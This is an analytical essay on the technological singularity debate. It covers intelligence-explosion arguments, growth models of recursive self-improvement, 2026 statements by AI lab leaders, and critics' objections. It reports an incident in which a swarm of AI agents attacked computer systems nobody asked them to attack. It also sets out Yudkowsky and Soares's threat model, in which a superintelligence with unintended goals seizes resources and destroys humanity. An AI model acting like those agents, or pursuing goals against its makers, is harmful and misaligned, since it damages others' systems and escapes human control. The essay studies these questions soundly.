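# Alarmism, false expectations and pseudo-problems in the debate on the technological singularity

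## What the singularity is and what critics call alarmism

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven technical progress outruns human prediction and control. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) leads to that point through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better systems, which do the research better still, and the cycle repeats. If each gain comes faster than the last, the process is called an intelligence explosion. Its expected product is superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians, novelists and engineers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, some with hope and some with dread. Critics have called the discussion alarmist, religious or empty, and much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for several ideas.

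### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that the two had discussed ever faster technical change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The argument now associated with the word comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

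Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the steps. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a little more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would all happen in 1978. He also wrote that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought a ceiling unlikely.

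The most widely quoted version is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought people would then have nothing left to invent, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was hardly sounding an alarm.

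Good's argument establishes at most that there is a loop, but the strength of the loop matters more. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. To sustain it, each improvement must trigger an average, *k*, of more than one further improvement of similar size. With *k* = 0.9, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − *k*) = 10 improvements in all, and then the process dies out. With *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements. Good's definition does not fix *k*, which may differ with the kind of work that machines take over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs better chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest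 delays because it requires only the training of new models, while the production loop requires new factories.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis to the limits of human foresight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage with its proviso and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He considered superhuman intelligence from any source the essence of the singularity, and listed four possible sources: computers that become "awake", networks that do so along with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Past that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He expected competition to carry the work forward whatever laws governments passed. He also described a world in which the singularity never comes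 because hardware growth levels off in the early 2000s, engineers cannot automate the design work, and nothing ever "wakes up".

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a trend with dates. The opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, available online as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes a future period in which technical change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, as people merge with their technology. In his models the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at the 2005 rate takes only twenty-five years. (A smooth doubling gives about 67 years of progress in that time and needs thirty years for the full hundred, which doesn't change the picture much.) Because the curve is smooth, Kurzweil could make forecasts where Vinge thought prediction would fail. He expected computers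 to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, now about three years away, and the singularity itself in 2045. The break in history would only be apparent, since mathematically "there is no discontinuity". He too quoted Good's passage, but left out the condition about docility.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest forms of these ideas support one another while the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's chip trends to 2099 assumes that people can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive, which Vinge denied, and that such minds would not change the pace of progress, which Good denied. Evidence about one version therefore does not apply to the others. A hardware slowdown would count against Kurzweil's curve but might not affect a loop that runs on software, and a steady hardware curve is little evidence about *k*.

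### Three components and two scenarios

Amnon Eden, of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, co-edited a 2013 volume in which known critics answered each essay on the singularity. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) summarized the careful accounts of the singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in a quantity such as computing power per dollar, economic output or the frequency of evolutionary milestones. Discontinuity is a turning point beyond which people cannot foresee events, much as an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon of a black hole. Superintelligence, in Eden's account, is intelligence so far above the human range that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

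Eden thought that all careful accounts share these components. That seems too generous, and they work better as a checklist. Von Neumann's remark includes acceleration and a break, but Vinge noticed that he seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. Kurzweil treats the break as only an impression. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden credits with a powerful counterargument, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier ones. The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but also described "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. Altman does not claim a break, so a critic who denies that one has occurred may not disagree with him.

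The word "singularity" also covers two scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent, and in the other, people do by amplifying their own intelligence. Eden observes that writers usually present the machine scenario as a catastrophe and the human one as a triumph, and that newspapers mix them up. The division is not quite that clear, since Vinge had hoped to find human amplification clearly safer but could not, because people have an evolved taste for deadly competition. Eden's point about films is stronger. Critics often attack the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a hateful machine hunts people down, but refuting that plot does not refute Good's argument, because nearly all serious writers on the subject also reject it and worry instead about systems indifferent to human welfare.

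### Possible, likely, near, and a reason to act now

People who mean the same thing by "singularity" can still disagree about four separate claims: that it is possible, that it is likely, that it is near, and that people should act on it now. For example, an engineer may agree that a garden shed on a sea cliff could fall into the sea, but think it unlikely because the cliff is granite. If the cliff is clay, she may think the fall likely but eighty years away. If the cliff is crumbling, she may expect the shed to fall next winter and still advise the owner to do nothing, because he plans to demolish it in the autumn. There can also be a reason to act even if the earlier claims are not all true. If a family is asleep in the shed, even an unlikely fall is reason enough to move them.

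Writers on the singularity bridge these gaps with extra premises, which are the parts of their arguments most open to challenge. Vinge relied on competition to get from "possible" to "inevitable", and on the hardware trend to get to "near". The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed only "likely". The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he thought the outcome depended on current trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible, and that nobody could guarantee either in advance. They accordingly distinguish "strong" transformationalists, who think AI will inevitably transform society radically, from "weak" ones, who think it is likely to, and contrast both with skeptics. The dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. AGI is less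 demanding than superintelligence, so someone can expect AGI soon and still doubt that superintelligence will follow.

Saying that the singularity is near, or that people should act now, means little without a date or a specific action. Vinge had heard the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he specified that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century and wanted people to build it early. According to Eden, the computer scientist Bill Joy also took the prospect seriously, but in 2000 he proposed outlawing research that might lead to it.

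### Alarmism and the errors around it

Alarmism is presenting a danger as more likely, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. False reassurance is the opposite error, presenting a danger as more remote or less likely than that evidence supports. Both depend on how far a claim departs from the evidence, so neither can be identified by tone alone. Eden complains that an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", and that using such labels treats the debate itself as illegitimate. Eden is involved in this dispute because his own think tank studies these risks, but he is right that the label gives readers nothing to check.

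A false expectation is a belief about what a technology does or will soon do that the evidence available at the time does not support. It can be hopeful or fearful, and the technology may be real. Kurzweil gives the example of the Internet bubble of 1997–2000, in which share prices rose far beyond what any reasonable expectation of growth could justify, while Internet use grew smoothly through the boom and bust.

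A pseudo-problem is a question that looks substantive but has no testable content or rests on a confusion of concepts. Müller (2020) provides a possible example in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence is a single dimension on which every agent can be ranked. If that assumption is confused, there is no scale on which machines could pass humans, so the question of when they will do so has no answer. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the charge of alarmism, because nobody can overstate the probability of an event that has no definite content. A critic who makes both charges must be aiming them at different versions of the singularity.

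A warning should be judged mainly by the evidence available when it was made, because a single outcome is weak evidence about the method behind it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood and is exactly right about the risk. Nine times out of ten no flood comes, and an audience that looks only at outcomes will call her an alarmist. Repeated misses are much stronger evidence against a forecasting method. If an alarmist puts the yearly risk at 50% and a sober forecaster puts it at 5%, one year without a flood multiplies the odds in favour of the alarmist's figure over the sober one by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. Five such years, if they are independent, cut those odds to about a twenty-fifth of what they were.

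Vinge's paper shows how the standard applies to a real warning. In 1992 he had the results of a workshop on thinking machines. Most participants expected hardware as powerful as the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another minority conjectured that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge reports this spread in the body of the paper and grants that the singularity may never happen. In the abstract, however, he writes that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He expresses more certainty there than his evidence allowed, and that would be true even if superhuman AI arrived tomorrow. The charge of alarmism is much harder to make against the body of the paper.

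### Five positions

Five positions organise the debate, and some people hold more than one of them.

- The singularity is near or has begun, as Kurzweil and, more recently, Altman have maintained.
- It is possible but not close, the view of the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, whom Eden cites for the objection that AI systems remain narrow, rigid and brittle.
- It is a pseudo-problem or an article of faith, a position to which the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors come close when they call belief in the singularity "fideistic", that is, resting on faith.
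- Even a small chance justifies attention now, which Müller defends at least for discussion of the risk, because those who find the event improbable may turn out to be wrong.
- The alarm draws attention from the harms of existing AI and serves the industry or its ideology, a family of charges with unlikely members: Fisher and Severini cite the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, who trace techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some of the chief executives now warning of AI of wanting regulation that would shield them from competitors.

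## The case that the singularity is near

Anyone who thinks the singularity is near has to defend two claims: that machines will eventually surpass people, and that this will happen soon. The arguments for the first claim are philosophical and get most of their strength from I. J. Good. The arguments for the second depend on how much AI research is already done by AI systems, and most of them date from 2026. Neither claim establishes whether the event would be good or bad, although most of their proponents have strong views on that question.

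### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the first claim its most careful form. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, each of which assumes that no "defeater" intervenes:

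1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++, again soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long unless a defeater prevents it. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a general loss of interest in it. Lacking the capacity does not count as a defeater, because if it did, the conclusion would be trivially true.

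Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument depends on an existing AI technique. Chalmers also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the premise could be true even if a machine could never be conscious or really understand anything. He grants that the premise could be false if the brain relies on non-mechanical processes that nobody can copy, or if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck.

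The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not make the children cleverer. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so someone who accepts that such systems will reach human level but denies that they will pass it would have to argue that human intelligence happens to lie near some limit. Chalmers thinks that would be a surprising coincidence.

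The third premise is Good's loop. Chalmers identifies its crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that this might fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence allowed only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would never stop, but together they would leave the machines only about 21% above where they started. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects, and compares an average person with Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer. The comparison is some evidence that talent matters, but not that each further increase in talent adds as much design ability as the last.

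Chalmers also rebuilt the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version assumes only that some capacity amplifies itself, as programming ability might if better programmers can write still better programmers, and that other capacities people care about rise along with it. He summarized it as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". A critic can argue that no capacity amplifies itself for long, that the one that does has little to do with science or power, or that people (or the machines) will choose not to continue. Chalmers thought the last of these was the most likely to stop the process.

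Chalmers was cautious about dates. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He thought software was the bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His argument therefore supports the claim that the singularity is likely, but gives little reason to think it is near. Those who now say it is near believe that the software already exists or almost does.

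### The feedback loop as a growth model

The proportionality thesis has a counterpart in the models economists use for research. Let A be the level of AI software, for example the amount of useful work it gets from given hardware, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and at lower values the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, constant effort yields constant percentage growth, and at higher values each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

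When people do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies hire. If AI systems do it, R rises with A, because better software amounts to more or better researchers. Setting R equal to A makes the percentage growth rate of software A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. As A increases, the percentage growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1 (exponential growth), and falls if r is below 1. This threshold resembles the one for Yudkowsky's *k*, except that below it progress continues at a falling percentage rate instead of dying out.

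With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.71 at r = 2 and 1.35 at r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the two cases develop as follows.

| Doubling | Length at r = 2 (months) | Total time at r = 2 | Length at r = 0.7 (months) | Total time at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 20.5 | 16.2 | 28.2 |
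| 3rd | 6.0 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 49.9 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 33.7 | 39.4 | 118.5 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 39.7 | 173.9 | 642 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. At r = 2 they take three years and four months, and in theory the infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the following six weeks. At r = 0.7 the first ten take more than fifty-three years. The first doubling takes one year in both cases, so one year of fast progress is weak evidence about which case applies to AI.

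Older arguments relied on the even stronger assumption that good ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). Chalmers quotes a schedule from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, in which machine speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and reaches infinity after four years. Each doubling can take half as long as the last only if β is zero. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

The equation omits several real limits, including one that undermines its run to infinity. In the equation, every small gain in A raises R at once, but a real system can help with research only after people or machines have designed it, trained it and put it to work. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. He shows that growth cannot head for infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly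 approaches zero. If every trip takes three months, for example, only four fit into a year, and four finite improvements give a finite result. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote, so his result does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

Research also needs hardware. If a million automated researchers have to share the same number of chips as before for their experiments, R no longer grows as fast as A. Copies of one system may also tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. With λ = 0.5 and r still at 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the thousandfold gain takes a little over five years.

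Work that AI cannot do also limits the speedup. Suppose AI does 90% of a research project a hundred times faster, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. The whole project then goes about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast machines could not make it more than ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In addition, r may not stay constant as the easier ideas run out, and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency may bring a much smaller gain in what the software can accomplish in the world.

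### The statements of 2026

Most people who now argue that the singularity is near claim that the loop has started to close. This is a much weaker claim than saying that r is above 1, so the exact conditions they state matter.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has given some of the most specific odds. In May 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. His estimate covers only the automation of AI development. Progress could still slow after that if each generation were harder to improve than the last.

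A month later Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro made the case at greater length in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, without giving odds. They define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They write that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. By then Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged and could run a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but it was much worse at deciding which problems were worth working on.

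Favaro and Clark answer the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters. They argue that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. If Claude never learns to choose good problems, people can still choose them and direct far more work than before. If it does learn, it can take over the last part of the job that people still do. Favaro and Clark concede that nobody knows whether current training methods can produce that judgement.

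They describe three futures. In the first, progress stalls because returns to scale diminish, because good judgement needs a new idea, or because chips and electricity run short. They include this one "for completeness" and think it unlikely, since no capability they measure has yet stopped improving on trend, though they acknowledge that an S-curve would look the same until it bends. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and they think events are probably heading there. The third is full recursive self-improvement, which they call plausible if the trends continue and AI systems acquire the abilities behind "transformative human ingenuity". Even then, they expect clinical trials, elections and factories to limit how fast most people's lives change, which is very different from the singularity Vinge described.

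Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. This need not contradict "not there yet", because Favaro and Clark reserve the term for full autonomy, while Amodei also applies it to a partial loop. On 30 November he still held that AI models could not build their successors without human help, though they might be able to "in the near future", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The same report mentions a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve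 nearly twice as fast. That is a large effect but well short of an explosion.

Whether the singularity is near depends on how it is defined. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition, any useful AI help with AI research is enough, so the singularity has already happened. Vinge's definition, a point beyond which humans cannot foresee the future, requires much more.

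Amodei's nearest-term forecast in the opening part of his September essay is a warning about AI agents. He refers to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm would not have to be superintelligent or to have improved itself, so someone could accept this warning and still reject the singularity altogether.

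Amodei wants to slow down, because he thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time, so it would rule out the run to infinity. But if each generation brought one doubling, a 14-day minimum would have no effect in the r = 2 example until the eleventh doubling, when software had already improved a thousandfold. A minimum of 60 to 90 days would take effect at the sixth or seventh. In *Dario Amodei quantifies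 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14 days to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

At the end of September, twenty-two researchers set out the mechanism in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. By an intelligence explosion they mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is looser than Good's loop, since a single jump to ten times today's pace would satisfy it even if the pace then levelled off. They observe that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Because anyone with the hardware can copy an AI system, full automation could add the equivalent of millions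 more, and these systems would build better successors. On timing, the researchers report only that "some experts" think full automation could come within the next few years.

The paper also quantifies the loop. In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the journalist 董静 (Dong Jing) reports for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that the researchers cite historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research becomes fully automated and similar returns persist, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both conditions are demanding. The historical data come from research that people did, usually with growing supplies of hardware, and the same returns may not hold for machines with a fixed supply.

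An r above 1 makes an explosion possible, but how soon it could happen also depends on how fast software is improving at the start. In the simple model with λ = 1, a tenfold speed-up within eighteen months of full automation requires the first doubling of software to take no more than 5.6 months if r is 1.9, or 2.2 months if r is 1.2. If the first doubling took 12 months, the speed-up would take a little over three years with an r of 1.9 and more than eight years with an r of 1.2.

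The researchers call the explosion uncertain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report, says that hardware limits, the difficulty of fully automating the work and diminishing returns to research could all slow or prevent it, and adds that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity. The researchers are also unsure about the consequences, since new technologies might still take time while people build supply chains for them, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), which relays the point from the Guardian. In their own summary, they write that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. They lean towards thinking an explosion is possible but do not claim it is on its way, and they want governments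 to prepare because they cannot rule it out.

### Danger at any date

People can expect an intelligence explosion soon without expecting it to be a disaster. The Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. It treats an AI takeover as one challenge among several and describes longer lives and material abundance. Clark included a story about what a positive singularity might look like in *Import AI 458* (2026), an issue of his newsletter. Chalmers listed an end to poverty and an end to the human race among the possible results and declined to say which was more likely.

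In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods and understanding. They do not say when that would happen. They consider the date hard to predict but the outcome easy, much as a person can be sure that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing the path of any molecule.

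Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI systems. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into the system directly. Nobody can yet tell from these numbers what goals the system will pursue. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later, when the system has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. They conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals other than those its makers intended.

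A system much more capable than humanity could wipe out humanity without hating anyone. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy and material, but people need both and might also interfere. The system would win a conflict over these resources, perhaps by means that nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers normally learn from failures, whereas the first serious failure here would leave nobody to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems may not help, because a weaker system has never been in a position to win.

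The weakest step is the inference that because nobody can choose the machines' goals precisely, those goals will be fatal. Training might produce goals that are imperfect but close enough for people to live with. Several machines might also restrain one another. Chalmers similarly suggested that other machines might be able to control a machine determined to build ever greater successors, unless it was the first of its kind. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that machines which restrain one another have no particular reason to protect people. The evolution analogy is also open to dispute, since AI developers can inspect and retrain their systems in ways that evolution could not.

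Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei about whether lessons from today's systems will apply to much stronger ones. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If he is right, a near singularity is dangerous because it leaves less time to learn from them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, another year or two of the same research would mainly postpone the disaster, and only a much better understanding of how AI systems acquire goals could prevent it. Unless someone reached that understanding first, an intelligence explosion in 2088 would be as fatal as one in 2028.

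Their argument has no date, so a missed deadline cannot refute it and a fast year for AI research cannot confirm it. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, by contrast, has made a claim about both the danger and its timing. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026, shortly after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning of extinction, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. A critic could accept that capabilities are growing quickly but deny that people will lose control of them, or accept the danger but deny that it is close.

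## The case that it is possible but not close

Many critics of the singularity accept that machines may one day surpass people. Some think that day is far off. Others expect it within decades but deny that an intelligence explosion will follow, or that most people will feel the effects suddenly. All of them point to something that slows the process, and their arguments depend largely on how strong that effect is.

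### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in the article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They granted that a singularity might one day occur but denied that it would come by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast chips. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three routes were too slow.

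They blamed a "complexity brake", by which the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2015), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Because the brain is a finite set of neurons, they expected the brake to ease one day, but not in the foreseeable future.

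Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. The computer scientists Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, cast doubt on this by noting that biologists have mapped almost all the wiring of a nematode worm but learned little from the map about how its simple brain works.

Progress in building AI from scratch has weakened the argument more. Engineers built today's language models by training large networks on text, without a detailed theory of the brain or even of the networks. The brake may still apply to understanding those networks, but then it would slow the work of making AI safe more than the work of making it capable.

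Allen's prediction can't be checked until 2045. But as AI Impacts points out, he and Greaves offered no measure of progress, so their article doesn't establish whether slow progress is too slow for a singularity by then. Nor does a complexity brake rule out a software explosion. In the previous section's growth model, a brake means that β is above zero, which is true both when r is 2 and software explodes and when r is 0.7 and it doesn't.

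### Walsh's case against a runaway

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) is less sceptical about dates. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, he predicts superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056. But he doubts that a machine able to redesign itself would become exponentially more intelligent.

He starts by noting that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so "exponential" means little without a specified scale. This is a fair criticism of imprecise claims, but how we measure a machine's intelligence doesn't change its effects on the world, such as whether it does a year of research in a day.

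Walsh also argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes the reply that a machine might also have better mental representations than people, which would improve the quality of its thinking. The dog is also a poor comparison if the machine already thinks about as well as a human researcher.

Walsh also disputes the idea that human intelligence is a tipping point. He argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are not special, so there is no reason the intelligence explosion should start at their level. A defender can answer that the threshold is the ability to do AI research, which so far only people have had. Walsh calls this circular because it assumes that people are clever enough to build a machine that can set off the process. He is right that this is an assumption, but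 experiments can test it.

Walsh counts his distinction between doing a task and getting better at learning among the strongest objections. In 2016 he could write that better speech recognition had not improved deep learning, and that people had worked out every improvement to it. Claude's part in Anthropic's research has since made that observation out of date. The distinction still holds in a narrower form, because Claude is weak at choosing problems.

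Walsh's argument from diminishing returns uses the halving series that Chalmers considered, but with a first gain of 50% instead of 10%, so the machine never quite doubles its intelligence. That ceiling depends heavily on the halving, which Walsh offers only as an illustration. If the first gain were the same but each later gain were 99% of the one before, the machine would approach 51 times its original level. Gains of a half, a third, a quarter and so on have no ceiling, although their total grows more and more slowly.

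Finally, Walsh points to physical limits and to problems that no realistic computer can solve exactly. If the work doubles with each item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. He concedes that such results mostly concern the worst case, and that nothing suggests people are near the limits of intelligence. People face the same hard problems, so a machine could far surpass human intelligence without solving those problems exactly.

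In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matches each of Walsh's six arguments with one he had published a year earlier. He had also considered the evidence for an intelligence explosion and leaned towards thinking it would happen. Two people can evidently accept much the same list of obstacles and disagree about the outcome, because the list doesn't include how large each obstacle is.

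### Thorstad and the value of r

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. Fast growth often stops early. In 1960, for example, world population was growing hyperbolically, and a well-known model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

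Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, which relate to r in different ways. His claim that good ideas become harder to find is directly about β, and therefore r. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

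The chip figures undermine one of Bostrom's arguments. Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom let recalcitrance fall as intelligence rose, and got a machine that improves a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. He inferred the fall from Moore's law by assuming that research effort had been roughly constant, which Thorstad points out was false.

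But the same figures imply an r of about 5, well above 1. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, even though ideas became much harder to find. Chips are not AI software, the effort included expensive factories that automated researchers could not replace, and Moore's law has since slowed. Still, Thorstad's leading example is compatible with an explosion. A reader commenting on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that progress can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last.

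Thorstad's argument about intelligence and computing power affects r less directly. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

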